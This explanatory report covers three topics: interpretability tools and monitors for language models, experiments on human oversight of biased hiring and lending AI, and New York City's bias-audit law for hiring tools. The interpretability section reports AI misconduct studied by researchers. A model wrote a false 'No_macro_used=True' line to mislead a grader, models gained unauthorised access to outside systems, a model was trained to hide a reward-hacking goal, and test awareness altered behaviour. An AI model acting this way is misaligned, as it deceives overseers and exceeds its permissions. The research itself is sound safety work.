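Researchers once did this work by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes early studies in which people examined individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates activations into a much larger set of features. A feature here is a pattern inside the model, not an input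 to it. One might be active on text about rabbits and another on text about unpaid invoices.

These features can number in the millions, too many for people to inspect, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Inspecting a million features at five minutes each would take one person about 40 working years.

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain features. Software first collects passages in which a feature is highly active, and a model writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict in which new passages the feature will be active. Software compares these predictions with the feature's real activity and calculates a score, such as the share of correct predictions.

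A description can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the 500 passages about rabbits in a set of a million. The model describes the feature as "animals", and 20,000 of the passages mention an animal. The test uses 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 random passages where it is not. The description correctly predicts activity in all of the first 100 and wrongly predicts it in about two of the others, so it scores 99%. Across the whole million, the feature is active in only 2.5% of the passages that fit the description. The score doesn't reflect this because passages about rabbits make up half of the test but only 0.05% of the full set.

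Near misses make a better test. If we replace the 100 random passages with 100 about cats and horses, the description is wrong about all of them and its score drops to 50%.

Broad or inaccurate labels matter when people use features to flag possible problems. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's published report on the model's testing), describes software that flagged training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", responded to words like "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A label such as "talk of wrongdoing" might fit that activity equally well. Only the original label suggests anything like guilt, though the transcript is worth reviewing under either.

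Automated descriptions help people find useful parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, for which nobody has labelled examples in advance.

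### Turning activity into sentences

Some newer tools generate text directly from activations. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, but the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained to answer such questions sometimes confidently made things up. Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations without being given a question.

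It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, and a standard measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

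For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the tool gives 0.15, the tool reduces the error by a fraction of 0.70. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the tools in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score means that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but individual sentences can still be false, and the text need not be readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

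The descriptions contain many false claims, and further training did not make them rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens, so the researchers looked for repeated themes. However, they measured accuracy only on claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning could be quite different.

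Simpler tools have less scope for fabrication. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses a fixed calculation at each layer of the model to read out the concepts represented there. Its output gives a reader less information than a paragraph of explanation does.

Generating the paragraphs takes a lot of compute, at about 500 tokens for every activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the practical limit, would produce 5 million tokens of description. That is too much for people to read, so they have to sample the descriptions or ask another model to search and summarise them, which adds another possible source of error.

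When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, they thought it took too much computation to run on every token during a model's training. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that turn a model's activity into text were feeding monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A false claim from a secondary monitor mainly wastes an investigator's time, and another safeguard may catch what the monitor misses. If people relied on the monitor alone, its false claims could do more harm and its misses would go uncaught.

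### What the tools reported and how people checked

Anthropic used the new tool while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions of its activity referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

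The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples, which is good evidence because the examples exist whether or not the tool's descriptions are right. Retraining the model without them would show more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and contained references to deception. The researchers checked the descriptions using attribution graphs, which estimate how much different features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active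 while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

This confirmed the early calculation but not an intention to deceive. The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict without planning to hide it. Someone who read only one description could easily have reported that the model intended to deceive.

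The system card for Mythos Preview includes a case that is harder to settle. The model was told not to use macros (stored routines) in a task, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The tool's descriptions of the model's activity presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone can confirm from the code that the line was false, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from the tool's descriptions.

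The more recent card for Mythos 5.2 describes using such tools on many transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from a set of behavioural tests, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that the card gives little information on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. If it behaved better, the test results overstate its safety.

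### Testing an explanation

Researchers can test a machine-written explanation by checking whether it predicts new cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing recognition if a grader model found a reference to testing in any of its descriptions. Two members of the team graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

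If the descriptions are accurate, such references should be more common in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports them for 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every test.

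The differences between the rates mean more than the rates do. The method checks 50 tokens per transcript, so a tool that wrongly mentioned testing in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that the real error rate is well below that. The method also misses cases. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than were identified from the model's own written remarks, because 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response.

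Correct predictions do not prove that the model uses the information described, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already settled on a rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model:

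new activation = original activation + scaled (activation from edited text − activation from original text)

After the change, the model ended the couplet in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only show that adding "mouse" to a description makes the word more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often. The result is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

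Intervention can also answer the kind of question Cheema raises. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%, so the 0% result had come partly from the model recognising the tests.

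The remaining method uses a model with a hidden property that the researchers know because they put it there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it had learned reward models favour. Reward models are programs that score answers during training. The model's training data included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

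The auditor was an AI agent that could question this model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours all came from exploiting known biases in reward models. Another model graded its reports, using rules that two researchers had adjusted to match their own judgement of 22 reports. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

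That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. Repeating the audit might help, since five independent runs with a 13% success rate would include at least one success about half the time. But in a real audit nobody knows the answer, so a person would have to recognise the correct report among the others. The auditor also knew there was something to find, so the test does not measure the false positive rate for ordinary models.

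The tool's success also depended on which layer of the model it read, and a version that read a later layer did not mention reward models. When auditors could search the initial training documents, they often found the invented research almost immediately, and the new tool gave no further benefit.

### Outside review

Anthropic's searches of its own records have also been incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, and then found a fourth incident.

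It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a detection rate as low as about 47%. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

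METR has also reviewed conclusions from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the chance that Anthropic's models could cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also found the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

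METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they saw no other internal evidence, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

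METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data to examine the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

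## Hiring and lending advice from fair and biased systems

Employers and banks that use AI to assess applicants often leave the final decision to a person. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect people from discrimination. But recruiters and loan officers can't examine a model's internal activity the way Anthropic's researchers do. They usually see one application at a time, with the system's advice and perhaps some reasons for it.

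In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people overseeing AI prevent discrimination. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a system designed to be fair, and 477 had advice from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account.

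### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted participants to choose between real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes. As a stand-in for a loan, they received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to repay. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points. The professionals also had money at stake, because recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned what their borrower repaid.

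The researchers then trained a fair and a generic model for each task to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. All four models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models were fair only in the sense that they lacked those two inputs. The researchers had first tried reweighting the training data, a standard method, but it did not work well enough for gender and nationality at the same time. Removing the two inputs lowered accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

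Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those with AI advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic, such as "Male ++" beside one and "Female −−" beside the other. These grades came from LIME, a feature-attribution method that approximates a complex model with a simple one. The researchers told participants outright whether their system took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

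To measure discrimination, the researchers estimated how each difference between applicants A and B changed the probability of choosing A. In simplified form,

P(choosing A) = 0.5 + g × G + n × N + effects of other differences

G is 1 if A is a woman and B is a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. N is coded the same way for Italians and Germans. Without AI advice, *g* was 0.042, so participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The published coefficients imply that German participants chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, and Italian participants did so about 51% of the time.

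### What participants did with the advice

Participants followed the two systems equally often, although the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more. They did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the systems recommended:

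| Average result | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by chosen borrowers | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by recommended borrowers | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by chosen workers | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by recommended workers | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants did about as well as if they had chosen at random. They would have earned more by following either system, so by that standard they relied too little on the advice. However, the table may overstate the earnings they missed, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and had no separate test set.

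The generic system still influenced who got the job or the loan. Participants who used it chose Italians less often, and their choices shifted towards men. According to the report's summary and a shorter paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the shift towards men produced a bias against women, but one of the report's results sections describes only a smaller bias against men. The change was clearest among male participants, who went from favouring women to favouring men. Human review therefore didn't keep the system's bias out of the decisions, although it probably reduced its effect, since participants rejected so much of the advice.

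With the fair system, the bias in favour of women disappeared, but German participants still favoured Germans. It is unclear why leaving out gender changed people's choices when leaving out nationality did not. The gender bias had been only about four percentage points, so its disappearance was a modest change.

The researchers also tested whether accurate and unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate, a risk Khan proposed in 2023. Suppose a woman would score 7 at a job and a man would score 6, and a recruiter hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better. With accurate scores, the recruiter hires the man. Without them, the recruiter might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire her. The experiment found no sign of this effect. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as with none.

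### What participants said about their choices

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 participants, and seven of them joined group workshops. Many saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI.

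They were happy to use AI to process data but less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also thought they were better at seeing how a person's circumstances fit together, whereas the AI seemed to grade each characteristic separately. In fact, the models did combine characteristics, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's simplified explanations had encouraged the mistake.

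Participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. These requests are reasonable, but 13 volunteers can't tell us why the other participants chose as they did.

### Explanations and perceived fairness

The generic system's bias was shown on the screen, and the researchers had told participants about it, yet they rated both systems equally fair. How much they said they had relied on the advice also did not predict how often they followed it. An organisation therefore can't find out whether a system is biasing decisions just by asking its users.

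Other studies suggest that people do resist a biased system if they recognise the bias for themselves. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which 260 people considered German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI's recommendations when they noticed the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues cite another, by Jussupow and colleagues, in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system.

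Wilson and colleagues also cite Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) for the point that an explanation's effect on over-reliance often depends on its type. Whether the explanation names gender or only something associated with it could matter for fairness. Suppose a lender's system approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else, and 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women have a high income. The impact ratio is 0.6, but the explanation for each rejection mentions only income, which seems reasonable for a lender to consider. Experts at one of the Joint Research Centre's workshops similarly questioned whether leaving out gender and nationality guarantees that its fair system is fair.

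### Why reviewing one case at a time misses group disparities

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications apply for interviews. In each group, 30 applicants are clearly strong, 30 are clearly weak and 40 are borderline, so that a sensible recruiter could accept or reject them. An AI system recommends the following:

| Applicants | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly strong | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
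| Borderline | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Clearly weak | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, yet a reviewer who checks all 200 recommendations one by one has no reason to object to any of them. For example, the system rejects a borderline woman with relevant experience because of a gap in her work history, but accepts a borderline man with a similar record because of his experience. Either decision is defensible. If the system had accepted half of the borderline applicants in each group, ten more women and ten fewer men would have got interviews, but nobody can identify which women and men those would have been.

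A reviewer who kept a tally would need many cases to notice the bias. Out of ten men and ten women, the biased system would accept about six men and four women on average. But an unbiased system that gave every applicant a 50% chance would also accept at least two more men than women about a quarter of the time. With 100 applicants of each gender, the unbiased system would accept at least 20 more men than women only about 0.3% of the time.

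People can't easily see their own biases this way either. Unaided participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured women by the equivalent of choosing 13 women instead of 12 in 24 pairs of a man and a woman. Each participant made only 12 choices, and not all of them involved mixed pairs. The researchers could detect the bias because they had 5,520 choices to analyse.

Case-by-case review is still useful for catching individual mistakes, such as a qualification the system missed. A gap between groups does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications.

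### The résumé-screening experiment

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University studied how people respond when candidates are about equally good. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people recruited online, who were not professional recruiters. Participants had four minutes for each decision to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

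The researchers simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the average they had measured in three real language models. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate level is plausible, since *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a simulation in which some systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

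The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates than others:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, they favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. They resisted severe bias slightly, but it still had a large effect. Participants who chose both White candidates also had to choose one of the others, so the 90% figure does not mean that they rejected everyone else.

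The influence seems far greater than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the strongest advice moved choices only about five percentage points from an even split. Several differences might explain this. The résumés were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. They also had little time, and nobody had told them that the AI was biased. The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals with money at stake who had stated their own preferences first. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered. Wilson and colleagues also excluded 345 of 2,300 decisions because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Excluding these decisions may have made people look somewhat more compliant than they were.

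Participants with a low opinion of the AI's advice could still be swayed by it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Participants who said the advice was unimportant changed their decisions by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. They may have found the familiar bias easier to recognise. This analysis was exploratory.

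### Group-level reports, training and different tasks

Reviewers could do better with a report of acceptance rates by group, which would reveal the gap in the worked example. Someone with authority over the system could then change how it treats borderline applicants. The report needs to cover final decisions as well as the AI's advice, because German participants favoured Germans even when the system ignored nationality.

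EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test either idea. Feedback alone may not be enough, since participants in the fact-checking experiment remained overconfident despite receiving it.

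The evidence for bias training is weak. Some participants in the résumé experiment took an implicit association test before screening. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The effect of task order also depended on the job's status, not on the AI's recommendations. The test may have made choices less stereotyped in general without making people better at resisting a biased system.

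Training also leaves much of the work to users. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), argues that people should keep thinking critically but should not bear all the responsibility. Her reason is that the scientists who build these systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

Changing the task looks more promising. People in the résumé experiment chose fairly when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. An employer could therefore withhold recommendations on borderline candidates, or test and correct the system before anyone uses it. Withholding recommendations would not remove people's existing biases, such as the German participants' preference for Germans, but a well-designed system might reduce some of them. Gaudeul and colleagues cite two field experiments on recruitment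 in the technology industry, by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2023), in which AI helped to close the gender gap. The AI corrected evaluators' beliefs, and women were more willing to apply because they thought it would treat them more fairly.

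## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

A table of acceptance rates by group can reveal a bias that reviewers miss when they look at one applicant at a time. Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to publish such a table for some of the software they use in hiring. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

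### What employers have to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. In the notice, the employer must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process, although it need not offer one.

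*NYC Local Law 144* (2021), archived by AGORA, sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so 30 days of use could lead to fines of up to $44,000.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars auditors from auditing a tool they helped to develop, distribute or use. They also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial stake in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

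### How a tool escapes the law

The law covers software that uses AI or statistical models to score, classify or recommend candidates, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rule defines this phrase narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

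Suppose a company ranks applicants by combining a software score, a writing test and a recruiter's rating. The company needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the score may still determine who gets an interview.

A tool can need an audit even if a person makes the final hiring decision. For example, software that only screens résumés and schedules interviews needs one if nothing else determines who gets through that stage. But an employer can avoid the law by saying that recruiters read every résumé and treat the score as one consideration among several.

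Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected to this restriction in a draft of the rule. It pointed out that with the vast majority of commercial tools, people still make the final decision after the software has sorted the applicants, so most applicants scored by software would probably have no protection. The final rule kept the restriction, which makes sense only if recruiters who see a score still make up their own minds, but participants in the résumé-screening experiment mostly followed the AI's recommendations.

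Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### From selection rates to impact ratios

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Either way, a group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate.

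The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants and selects the following:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Black | 48 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 81 of 200 (40.5%) |
| Total | 98 of 200 (49%) | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 179 of 400 |

Women have an impact ratio of 40.5/49, or 0.83, and so do Black applicants. Black women have a ratio of 33/50, or 0.66. The comparison by sex hides much of this gap because it averages Black women with White women, whom the tool treats almost as well as White men. The comparison by race also hides much of the gap because it averages Black women with Black men.

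An example in the department's rule shows a similar pattern. A tool scores 168 people for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.82 for women, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women.

### Small groups

The ratio of 0.33 in that example is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, the ratio would have been 0.44. Even a fair tool can produce such numbers by chance. If everyone had a 50% chance of a high score, three or fewer people in a group of 12 would get one about 7% of the time, and the example has 14 groups, most of them about this size or smaller. With the same 50% chance, a group of 12 compared with a group in which exactly half scored high would have a ratio below 0.8 about 19% of the time, but a group of 120 would have one only about 1% of the time.

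Dividing by the highest rate makes the problem worse, because that rate may be the highest partly by chance. In the example, two groups share the top rate of 75%, and one of them consists of four men.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's numbers. But how much chance affects a ratio depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. The 12 Asian women make up 7% of the sample, so the auditor has to report their ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, even though it would be quite precise.

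### Four-fifths is not a pass mark

Employers and auditors often compare impact ratios with 0.8, a threshold from US federal guidelines. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws on workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

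Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action after an audit. Employers must still obey other anti-discrimination laws, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

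Federal pressure on employers with low ratios may also be weakening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact, which covers practices that create unfair barriers for a group.

A ratio above 0.8 can be misleading too. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

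### What the audits leave out

An auditor does not have to check whether a tool's scores predict who will do the job well. A tool that scored people at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. Burrows points out that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires, but an employer can comply with Local Law 144 without knowing whether its tool does.

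The scoring rate may also bear little relation to how an employer uses the scores. If a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, 30 men and 10 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, for a ratio of 0.33. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

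Audits do not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying helped keep the law's focus on race and sex.

The calculations also cover only the tool's output, so the published ratios do not change if recruiters favour men among the candidates it recommends. The rule does not require a new audit when a vendor updates a tool during the year. A year is a long time to rely on one test, since one of the reference checkers described earlier doubled its false positive rate in four months under the same model name.

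An employer's published audit may contain little or no data about that employer. Auditors can pool records from several companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs and set different cut-off scores. When there are too few real records, auditors can use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports they collected. Some of these audits used scores from a random-number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate, so their results don't show how the tool treats applicants.

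Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the department does not let auditors use software to guess. Auditors must leave these people out of the ratios and report how many they left out. In one of the rule's examples, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, and the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.51.

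That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the missing data could matter. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered and do not have to report that decision. An employer with no audit may not use such software, may have decided that its software is not covered, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

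Existing audits are hard to find because the city has no central collection. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes its study with Cornell University and Data & Society, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

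The published ratios look mostly good, with 96% of those in the *Null Compliance* sample above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits they studied included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are consistent because a full audit has 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations). If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of audits would include at least one. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. Some probably reflect small groups and others may reflect real bias, but the 53% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

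Many auditors also did not follow the definition of an impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio calculated this way cannot be above 1, but 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1. Auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Two reviews of the same companies

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the audit in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

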